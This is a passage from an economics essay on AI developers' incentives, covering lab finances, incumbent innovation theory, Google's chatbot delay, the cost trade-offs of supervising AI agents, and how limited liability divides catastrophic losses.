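Anthropic's operations generate cash even though the company reports an operating loss. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts its operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Of that $6.6 billion, $2.4 billion was interest on cash and investments that came in large part from its investors. Without the interest, the figure would have been roughly $4 billion. Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion is a poor measure of the business, because most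 of it reflects the rising value of shares that the company owes to holders of its convertible notes.

### Research or ordinary products

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Without the $9.7 billion it spent on research and development, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion. On these figures, Anthropic spends the money it makes from ordinary products on research, much as people who think belief in AGI drives the labs claim.

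The products wouldn't keep earning if the research stopped. Suppose Anthropic had stopped all research and then lost half its revenue every six months as rivals overtook its models. If the cost of serving customers, $2.4 billion at the start, fell in line with sales and all other costs stayed the same, the company would have made about $9 billion in the first half-year and $2 billion in the second, then lost more than $1 billion in the third. MarketWatch put the valuation Anthropic was seeking at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, more than a hundred times the $11 billion it would have made before the losses began. The halving is a guess, and a company that saw its sales falling would cut other costs too, but investors at that price would clearly be paying for products that don't exist yet.

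The split is much less certain for OpenAI. According to an unsigned memo from Galileo Research (2026), which relays leaked documents reported by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic would both be close to an operating profit without their training costs. The memo also includes a projection that OpenAI's training costs would reach $121 billion in 2028, about four times Anthropic's expected peak. It is secondhand and dates from May, so it is only a rough guide. If it is right, OpenAI's existing products nearly cover their own costs, and its large losses come from spending on future models.

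The third quarter offers some evidence on whether customers reward better models. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Williams suggested that demand for its products might be nearing saturation, in which case better models might not have helped much. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models had for a while compared poorly with its rivals' in practical quality. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50%. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* linked this rise to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. The timing supports Mowshowitz's explanation, since a saturated market should have slowed OpenAI too. But OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively, so better models don't account for all of its growth.

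These results give companies a commercial reason to stay near the frontier, meaning the most capable models available. They don't show that customers are paying for AGI. A company with no interest in AGI might still train a better coding model every few months, just as phone makers release better phones. Such a company would have less reason to fund research that could pay off only if AI became able to do nearly everything. Anthropic's accounts put both kinds of spending under research and development, and a single training run may serve both purposes.

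Some commercial pressure does lead away from AGI. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called them a "last resort". By August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the $50 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported at the end of September. Sales to businesses matter far more, and OpenAI's president said in November that they now supplied most of its revenue. So far OpenAI has added advertising and office products without giving up its research.

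If the belief position is right, developers will move from frontier research to products when capital becomes scarce. Merchant describes something similar in the early 2020s, when interest rates rose and AI companies urgently needed something to sell. But investors soon put enormous sums into AI, so developers have never had to choose between products and research. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand.

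Even a sharp cut in research wouldn't prove that belief had sustained it, because a drug company with no interest in changing the world also postpones expensive research when borrowing becomes difficult. A developer would give stronger evidence of belief if it kept spending on AGI after its managers had concluded that a cheaper strategy would earn more. Anthropic's founders could probably do this because they hold a majority of the shareholder votes. They could also cite the company's legal purpose, which Anthropic describes as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

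If the founders expect AGI to be both good for humanity and extremely profitable, they would spend the same money for either reason. So even if we knew they were sincere, we could not tell whether a purely commercial company would do the same, and we could not infer from a profitable quarter why they had started.

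## Do firms hold back inventions that undercut their own products?

A company that already profits from one product has a commercial reason to delay a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does, because some of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already making. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that the same monopolist may have the most to gain from innovating if a rival threatens to do it first. Which argument fits AI companies better depends on how much existing profit they have to protect and how soon a rival would take it anyway.

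### How a rival changes the calculation

Suppose an established firm, or incumbent, earns $100 million a year from a product and could replace it with a new one that would earn $130 million a year. If no other firm can make the new product, the incumbent gains only $30 million a year by introducing it. If development costs the equivalent of $40 million a year, the incumbent won't develop it.

Now suppose a new entrant will launch the product if the incumbent doesn't. The entrant would earn $50 million, and competition would cut the incumbent's profit to $40 million. If the incumbent launches first, it earns $130 million instead. That $90 million gain exceeds the $40 million cost, so the incumbent will pay it.

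The entrant gains only $50 million by winning the patent. If the patent goes to whichever firm spends more on research, the incumbent can secure it by spending slightly over $50 million a year. The incumbent is then left with just under $80 million, less than it earned before the threat appeared but about twice what it would have earned after entry.

In general, let *M* be the incumbent's profit if it introduces the new product and keeps the market to itself. If an entrant introduces the product instead, the incumbent earns *I* and the entrant earns *E*. The incumbent gains *M* − *I* by moving first and the entrant gains *E*, so the incumbent gains more whenever *M* is greater than *I* + *E*. In the example, *M* is $130 million and *I* + *E* is $90 million. The condition usually holds because a single owner has no competitor pushing its prices down. It can fail if the entrant is much better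 at making or selling the new product. If the entrant could earn $100 million while the incumbent still made $40 million, the entrant would outbid the incumbent.

An incumbent that wins the patent doesn't have to use it. If the new product would earn only $95 million a year, the incumbent would do better to keep selling the old one for $100 million. It would still be $60 million a year better off than if it had let the entrant in. But holding back an invention works only if a patent, or something like one, keeps everyone else out, and a lab that shelves a language model can't stop another lab from training one.

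The incumbent may also buy the invention instead of making it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that their result assumes nobody can sell a patent. An entrant that is better at research could win the race and sell the patent to the incumbent for between $50 million and $90 million, leaving both firms better off. On this view, large companies will often leave the inventing to start-ups and then buy them, as Google did with DeepMind.

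Arrow's result also covers only cheaper ways to make an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than an outsider to develop a new, higher-quality product, even with no threat of entry, because the outsider would have to compete with the old product. If the incumbent cut its old prices so far that the entrant earned only $20 million, the incumbent's $30 million gain would be larger.

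### When nobody knows who will win

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a firm is sure to invent something if it spends enough. Reinganum questioned that assumption in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). If research can fail, an incumbent that does nothing may keep earning its $100 million for years. Every dollar it spends on research brings the end of that income closer, while the entrant has no such income to lose.

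The same figures show the effect over a single year. Let *p* be the chance that the entrant would succeed if the incumbent didn't. The incumbent's invention is worth $90 million if it prevents entry, which has probability *p*, and $30 million otherwise, so it is worth 30 + 60*p* million dollars on average.

| Chance that the entrant would succeed | Incumbent's average gain from inventing ($ million) | Entrant's gain from inventing ($ million) |
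|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 50 |
| 10% | 36 | 50 |
| 33% | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 90 | 50 |

If the chance of entry is below one in three, the entrant has more to gain from the invention than the incumbent does. The entrant's advantage is larger if whoever makes the new product would take the whole market. The entrant would then gain $130 million and the incumbent would gain 30 + 100*p* million dollars, where *p* is the chance of entry. The incumbent's gain is smaller unless entry is certain. AGI, as its backers describe it, would let its maker take the whole market, so the theory suggests outsiders would pursue it harder than companies with a profitable business to lose.

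Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that incumbents often fail without making any such calculation. He thought well-run companies miss new technologies because they listen to their best customers. In the hard disk drive industry, which he studied, each new, smaller type of drive at first held less data than the old one, and the incumbents' main customers didn't want it. Managers who put money into the most profitable orders had no reason to back the new drive. Start-ups sold it to makers of smaller computers and improved it until it was good enough for the incumbents' customers too. If Christensen is right, incumbents hold back partly by mistake, and a company that saw the danger in time might behave differently.

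### Disk drives, processors and drugs

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tested these explanations on the same industry. Disk drives went through five sizes, from 14 inches down to 2.5. Igami wanted to explain why only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a new size, and why those that did moved about two years later than the entrants (Igami, 2013, an earlier draft).

He used trade reports to build a model of the industry's move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He estimated how readily buyers would replace one size with the other and how firms' profits changed as competitors entered and left. He then inferred the cost of innovation from the firms' actual decisions, and simulated the industry again with incumbents that ignored the damage to their existing sales. In the published version, that damage explains at least 57% of the innovation gap between incumbents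 and entrants. It held incumbents back even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and could innovate more cheaply than entrants.

The last finding fits poorly with Christensen's account, because a sluggish organisation should find innovation more expensive. Igami suggests that much of what looked like organisational inertia may have been a reasonable response to incentives. But his model assumes that managers forecast the industry correctly, so it isn't well suited to detecting the misjudgements Christensen described.

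Competition doesn't always speed up innovation. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 to study Intel and AMD, which together sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. They estimated what buyers would pay for speed and how effectively each firm turned research into faster chips, then simulated the market without AMD. Innovation would have been 4.2% faster, but prices would have been 50% higher, leaving consumers $12 billion a year worse off.

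Goettler and Gordon found that Intel would have innovated faster without competition from AMD. Processors don't wear out, and 82% of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements, so Intel had to persuade people to give up chips that still worked. Without AMD, it would have earned more on each upgrade and had more reason to develop better chips. They found that the result would reverse if enough buyers were purchasing their first computer.

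AI developers mostly rent out their models. A customer who pays for tokens this month has to pay again next month, whether or not the model has improved. An AI monopolist would therefore have less need than Intel to make its old product obsolete, and Arrow's argument should apply to it more strongly. Goettler and Gordon also found that two firms innovate faster than one when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Some business users of AI fit that description better than others.

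Evidence from the drug industry suggests that some firms buy competing inventions and stop developing them. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tracked more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies, comparing what happened to projects after another company bought them. A project counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, finished or in development, that treated the same kind of condition by the same mechanism. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects bought by companies without a competing drug. Before the purchases, the two groups had developed at similar rates.

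In one case, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other serious conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and didn't develop it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", or about 46 to 63 a year. The effect persisted among companies with only one drug, so it wasn't just a result of buyers keeping a company's best project and dropping the rest. The buyers weren't mainly after the staff either, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for them. The deals also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify antitrust authorities. Economists Incorporated's *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* calls the evidence strongly suggestive but not definitive. The consultancy notes that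 only about 20% of acquired projects are developed any further, whoever buys them. A 23.4% reduction would lower that figure to roughly 15%, and many of the lost projects would never have reached the market.

The effect was concentrated where the buyer's drug had few competitors and many years left on its patent. Leading AI companies have much less protection. One of them could buy a promising start-up and close it, but other developers would still be working on similar systems, often using published research.

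### Google's chatbots and its search revenue

Google had most of what it needed to make a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot that could discuss almost any subject, and in May 2021 it presented another, LaMDA, at its annual developer conference. Google didn't open either to the general public, though by the autumn of 2022 it was letting small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations. Two of the engineers behind Meena had left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

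OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023.

The delay fits the replacement effect. An ordinary page of search results has room for several advertisements, while a direct answer gives the reader less reason to click on anything. In February 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told the Financial Times that any profit Microsoft made from search would be extra, but Google had to defend all of its existing profit.

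Google's managers gave another reason for waiting. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. A trusted name is also something only an incumbent has to lose. The timing doesn't show which concern mattered more, because ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by waiting, as Gilbert and Newbery would predict, but also showed that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes.

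Google has since put AI answers above its ordinary search results and added AI Mode, a conversational form of search that it opened to all American users in May 2025. That October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said on its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users and was already increasing the total number of searches.

A year later, the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But year-over-year growth in search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) to 12% in the third, when revenue was $63.35 billion. This was the second slowdown in a row, and Google attributed it partly to lower earnings from AI Mode (Southern, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*,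 2026).

Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Google's filing that growth in ad clicks slowed to 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the price per click rose by 4%. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relays the case of a marketer who cut one client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit.

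On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. AI Mode was only part of the reason. *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that search revenue had missed forecasts and that the company was spending more cash than it brought in. Bank of America valued the search business at about 10 times its earnings, compared with 18.7 for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were apparently paying little for future growth in search.

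Google's search business is still growing, so these results don't show that AI has shrunk it. Landymore notes that search advertising supplied less than half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, largely because cloud revenue more than doubled. If search had kept growing at 17%, it would have brought in about $2.8 billion more in the quarter. The cloud business, which sells AI and computing power to companies, made $7.5 billion more in operating profit that quarter than a year earlier. AI as a whole may therefore be making Alphabet richer. But Google could have sold AI to companies without putting it into its own search engine, so the cloud profits don't explain why it introduced AI Mode.

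Competition better explains why Google offers AI Mode. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) points out that Google once had a near-monopoly on search and now competes with ChatGPT and Claude. As an invented example, suppose an AI search earns 70% as much as an ordinary one. If every AI search replaces an ordinary search, Google loses 30% of the revenue from each. But if half of them are searches that people would otherwise have taken to ChatGPT or not made at all, 100 AI searches earn as much as 70 ordinary ones and replace only 50. Google could therefore gain from AI Mode even though each search earns less.

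Google's conduct suggests that it expects to keep AI Mode. Rijo (2026) reports in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries in the week its shares fell. One user had reported that the AI Mode button was missing from his browser, and some news sites stated as fact that Google was testing removing the button, but Rijo found no sign that Google was giving up on AI Mode. Google may also hope to earn more from AI searches as it learns how to place advertisements in them.

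### Microsoft and its competitors

Microsoft had little to lose in search, but it has much to lose in office software, which it sells to companies at a fixed price per worker. An agent that writes reports and fills in spreadsheets might work without Microsoft's programs or reduce the number of workers who need them. Microsoft nevertheless committed about $13 billion to OpenAI over several years, and it named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, whose agents do much of the same office work.

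Fear of Google was one motive for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In a June 2019 email that became public during the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

Owning part of a competitor also offsets some of what a firm loses to it. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. If an OpenAI agent earned $20 billion a year and cost Microsoft's office business $10 billion, Microsoft's share of the gain would be $5.4 billion, leaving it $4.6 billion worse off before counting what it earned by renting computing power to OpenAI. Without the investment, Microsoft would have lost the whole $10 billion if someone would have built the agent anyway. But Microsoft's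 money made such an agent more likely, and may have brought it sooner.

Microsoft also adds AI to its own products in a way that protects the old business. It launched its Copilot assistant for office software at $30 a month for each worker, on top of the price of the software itself. If an autonomous agent let a customer dismiss 400 workers, Microsoft would lose 400 subscriptions to both products unless it charged for the agent in some other way. A seller that charges by the worker therefore has a reason to prefer supervised tools, even if it could build agents. This restraint is narrower than the kind Arrow described, and a change in pricing could remove it.

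### Companies with little to protect

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had no search advertising or office software business to lose, and it earned modest sums from selling model access to software developers. ChatGPT could displace at most part of that income, so nearly all of ChatGPT's revenue would be new. By Arrow's argument, OpenAI had almost no reason to wait. Anthropic was in a similar position when it launched Claude a few months later.

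The established companies could not easily have stopped them the way Questcor stopped Synacthen. Google, for example, owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, but it had no votes and no board seat, according to court documents reported by The New York Times, so its stake gave it no power to shelve Anthropic's models.

Both start-ups now have large businesses of their own, but these give them less reason to hold back new models than their current revenue suggests. Arrow's comparison depends on the profit a firm would keep if it didn't innovate, and an old AI model loses customers quickly once rivals offer better ones. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from recent models. If a model that earns 100 today would earn only 20 next year, a replacement that earns 130 adds 110, even though it displaces the old model completely.

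A developer with a secure lead, by contrast, might well delay a new model. If it could count on earning 100 next year without it, releasing the model would add only 30. (It might also keep the model for internal use, a separate motive.) Fewer competitors would make developers more willing to wait, at least with improvements to what they already sell.

A dominant developer's willingness to delay a new system would depend on how many customers the system would take from its existing products, which has little to do with how dangerous the system is. The developer might hold back a cheap, harmless model that would draw subscribers away from its expensive one. An agent that designed new drugs would take hardly any customers from the developer's coding assistant, so the replacement effect would give it little reason to delay the agent, even if the agent could also design a poison.

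## Do autonomous systems earn more than supervised ones?

Even a developer with no existing product to protect has to find buyers for its agents. Gwern expected customers to prefer agents to supervised tools, while Drexler thought bounded services would satisfy customers. Economists have estimated how much autonomy might add to a whole economy, and surveys and tests now give some idea of its value to a single buyer.

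### Tools and agents in the RAND model

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research institute, compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people, and firms can create more agents by buying computing power. The two economies are identical in 2025, and Sytsma simulated both 1,000 times up to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. For example, one agent might do the work of one to ten people.

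| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

A minority of runs with explosive growth raise the last figure. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's after 20 years. In 2% of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

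Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. Output in Tool World is *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65, where *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. In Agent World, *L* becomes *L* + *ωN*, where *N* is the number of agents and *ω* is the number of workers each one can replace. Population therefore limits growth only in Tool World. Tools in that world help researchers find new ideas, which raises *A*, but they don't directly make other workers more productive. The model therefore leaves out tools that would, for example, let one clerk check work that five used to do.

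Tool World's systems are also narrow, while Agent World's are general, so the comparison can't separate the value of autonomy from the value of generality. Neither world includes a general system whose user approves every action. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and that replacing workers causes no disruption. He presents the result as an upper bound, not a forecast.

Sytsma doesn't project wages or work out who would gain, but his equation can be used to estimate both roughly. Suppose that as many agents as there are human workers appear overnight, each as productive as a person, and that employers pay every worker what one more worker would add to output. Output rises by 57%, but each person's wage falls by about 22%. Human workers' total pay falls from 65% of output to 32.5%, and the agents' owners receive an equal share. Better technology and more machinery could later push wages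 back up. Sytsma warns that inequality could worsen even as output grows if a few entities own most of the AI. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, suggest that governments could consider regulation, special taxes or nationalisation if a few firms made very large profits this way.

A developer can't tell from these results what an agent would sell for. The largest gains in the model appear only when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. Agent World's growth advantage then reaches between 15 and 30 percentage points a year by 2045 (Sytsma gives different figures in different places). When agents make up less than a quarter of the workforce, the gains are marginal. A company deciding whether to give an agent its first job would receive almost none of that growth, so it has to look at its own costs.

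### What customers have bought

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

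Wider use of agents has not yet increased the share of companies reporting a profit gain from AI. In the survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant, which was also unchanged. The survey doesn't show whether companies that already profited from AI now profit more, and some of the agents may be too new to have had an effect.

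One reason may be that employers are keeping the staff whose wages an autonomous agent is supposed to save. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, the time saved adds nothing to profit unless the employer finds a use for it or cuts the payroll. In the previous year's survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce. Only about half that share reported a reduction this year, though 39% now expect one in the coming year.

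A developer can earn money from agents before its customers do. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens. A chat reply of 1,000 tokens brings in one cent, while an agent that uses two million tokens on a long job brings in $20. The developer gets the same $20 whether or not a person approves each step, but it can sell more tokens if agents work autonomously. A worker who must approve every step can keep only a few agents busy, while one who checks finished work can run dozens.

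There are limits to what customers will pay for AI. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their use of it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

So far, the clearest demand for agents is in software. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large organisations were scaling up coding agents. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product or feature because it could build one with such agents. Some spending on coding agents may therefore replace purchases from other software companies rather than programmers' wages.

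The AI developer Cohere (2026) collected descriptions of the tools agents can connect to and found a similar concentration. It cites an earlier analysis of 177,436 such tools, in which software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. These figures probably overstate the difference between software and other work, since programmers are the people most likely to publish and download tools. They also don't measure revenue or how often users let an agent act without asking.

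### What agents finish by themselves

OpenAI, a large user of its own agents, estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often they completed research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

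An agent that fails more than half the time can be worth paying for if someone checks its work. Suppose a task takes $400 of a researcher's time, an attempt by the agent costs $40, and checking the result costs $60. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, a success rate of *s* gives an average cost of 100 + 400 × (1 − *s*) dollars. At March's rate of 23%, that is $408, so it is cheaper for the researcher to do the task herself. The average falls to $316 at October's 46% and $184 at 79%. The agent breaks even at 25%, the success rate for code that runs finished models.

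Without the check, OpenAI would save another $60 per task, but 54% of the results it relied on would be incomplete or wrong. The improvement between March and October therefore made supervised agents profitable in this example, but unsupervised agents were still far from profitable.

Some researchers already use agents heavily. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the highest spending at $23,000 a day. But people remain involved. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's earlier figures from September showed that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI also left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. If 60 tasks in 100 succeeded, 20 failed and 20 were unclear, such a chart would show 75% success, though the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

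The models did worse in an outside test by Epoch AI, a research group, which gave six of them tasks from its own work and judged the results as it would a person's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had given the leading models at the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65%. Work of that quality may still save an employee time, but someone has to find and supply what is missing.

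The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI counted tasks that its researchers chose to give to agents, and they presumably chose tasks that suited them. Epoch asked for work as good as its staff's, including graphic design and plans for research projects, which are harder to mark as done or not done. Using a second AI system to check the first may not bring the work up to that standard. Copies of a model may share its blind spots, so a copy that replaced a company's human reviewer might approve the original's mistakes.

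### When to remove the reviewer

In the earlier example of violations that cost $1,000 each, supervision paid for itself above a violation rate of 2.4%. More generally, let *R* be the cost of a review, *p* the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *D* the loss from an error that gets through. A review prevents an average loss of *p* × *c* × *D*, so the buyer saves money by removing the reviewer when *R* is greater than that, or equivalently when *D* is less than *R*/(*pc*).

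Suppose a review takes ten minutes, costs $10 and catches 80% of errors.

| Agent's error rate | Largest loss per error at which the buyer should skip the review |
|---|---|
| 47% | $27 |
| 29% | $43 |
| 5% | $250 |
| 1% | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 |

The first two error rates come from *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026), which reports that the newer model solved 71% of 26 difficult coding tasks on its first try, compared with 53% for the older one. The sample is small, and Sobel's employer, Snorkel AI, sells data and test environments to AI developers. Even if the result is accurate, this large improvement raises the limit by only $16, while going from one error in a hundred to one in a thousand raises it by more than $11,000. Demand for unsupervised agents could therefore grow slowly while error rates are high and then spread quickly to many kinds of work.

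Delay raises the limits too. If waiting for a reviewer costs the buyer another $15 in lost time, *R* rises to $25 and every limit in the table becomes two and a half times as high. This is Gwern's argument about speed in dollar terms, and the delay matters most for cheap, urgent tasks.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Zhong in which each person or system in a chain of decisions can correct errors or introduce them. In the model, whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. Suppose the reviewer who catches 80% of errors also spoils 1% of the agent's correct answers. Once the agent's error rate falls below about 1.2%, she introduces more errors than she removes, and the buyer would do better without her even if she worked for free. Hadfield and Koh think people are likely to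 be the best final decision-makers at present, but that this could change.

A buyer can choose to review only some of an AI's work. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough gave nearly the best possible results. To see why, suppose an agent processes 100 invoices. It is confident about 80, of which it gets 0.5% wrong, and unsure about the other 20, of which it gets 10% wrong. Each uncorrected error costs $1,000, and the reviewer costs $10 per invoice and catches 80% of errors, as before.

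| What the reviewer checks | Cost of review | Average loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| All 100 invoices | $1,000 | $480 | $1,480 |
| The 20 doubtful invoices | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |

The cheapest arrangement lets the agent handle four fifths of the invoices unsupervised. It depends on the agent identifying when it is likely to be wrong, and a model that rates its own work above better work by a person may do this poorly. Buyers also need a reliable estimate of the error rate, which may be getting harder to obtain. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

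Copying an agent makes some mistakes more dangerous but also easier to find. A hundred copies of one agent might all misread the same rule at the same time, which a hundred clerks would rarely do. Hadfield and Koh point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. When mistakes spread more slowly, a little checking can be enough to catch them. If a fault affects all 1,000 payments an agent makes in a day, a manager can find it by looking at one.

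### Identity, contracts and responsibility

The loss *D* that a buyer takes into account depends partly on who pays for an agent's mistakes. Hadfield and Koh compare instructions to an AI system with an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation. One of their examples is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human employee would understand that this doesn't include selling counterfeit goods. An agent might need to be told, and nobody can list every exception in advance.

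Companies that trade with an agent also need to know whom to sue if it breaks an agreement. Firms register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, but agents have no equivalent register. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a legally responsible person or company. But few legal systems hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an employer is normally liable only for what its representative had real or apparent authority to do. If a buyer set a $500 limit and its agent ordered $50,000 of stock, the supplier might not know whether it would be paid.

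Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations, and require them to hold assets that a court could seize. If an agent with $10,000 caused $500,000 of damage, its victims would be left $490,000 short unless the buyer or the developer had to cover the rest. Limited liability creates the same problem with corporations, but here the responsible party would have even less at stake.

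Hadfield and Koh also discuss records of agents' past conduct, which would have to be hard to erase or fake, and licences for agents that work in fields such as law and finance. Such institutions could increase demand for autonomy, because a supplier would be more willing to accept an agent's order if it knew who was responsible for the agent. Some companies may now keep a person in charge only because somebody has to sign. But clear liability would also make careless buyers pay for harm that others currently bear, so some would start hiring reviewers.

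### Where autonomy pays now

Buyers currently have the most reason to let agents work alone when mistakes do little harm, show up quickly and can be undone. Much routine programming qualifies, because automatic tests catch a lot of faulty code before anyone uses it. So does some monitoring of training runs, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, although a missed fault could waste days of expensive computing. Small payments within a fixed limit may also qualify once the agent's error rate is low enough.

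Supervision still pays for itself in open-ended research, in the kinds of programming that agents usually get wrong, and in medical and legal work, where a single mistake can cost far more than a review. This matters for developers' revenue because some of the customers with the most to gain from the strongest models work in fields where mistakes are expensive. Kan and colleagues built their benchmark around the fields where they expect frontier models to have the greatest effect, including law, finance, chip design and cybersecurity. A law firm might pay a high price for Fable 5.2 and still have a lawyer read every contract. For now, a developer can earn more from such a firm by making its model more capable, even if a lawyer still checks the model's work.

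## Do markets punish developers for systems they cannot control?

A law firm that has a lawyer read every contract protects itself and its clients. But an agent that acts outside its developer's control can harm people who never bought anything from the developer, and customers have little reason to pay to protect those people. Markets restrain such systems only if enough of the harm comes back to the developer as lost customers, lawsuits or regulation.

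### How limited liability divides a loss

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 98% chance of gaining $0.3 trillion and a 2% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, about half of what the world economy produces in a year. Limited liability caps the owners' loss at $1 trillion, so their expected gain is 0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 1 = $0.274 trillion. The expected result for society as a whole is 0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 50, a loss of about $0.7 trillion.

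The owners expect to gain as long as the chance of disaster is below 23%, while society as a whole expects to lose if it is above 0.6%. Any benefit to customers would raise the 0.6% threshold, but only to about 6% even if they gained ten times as much as the owners.

Owners also have too little reason to pay for precautions. A testing programme that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would be worth $503 billion to everyone together but only $13 billion to the owners, so the owners would turn it down if it cost $20 billion.

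The gap opens only when the harm exceeds what the firm is worth.

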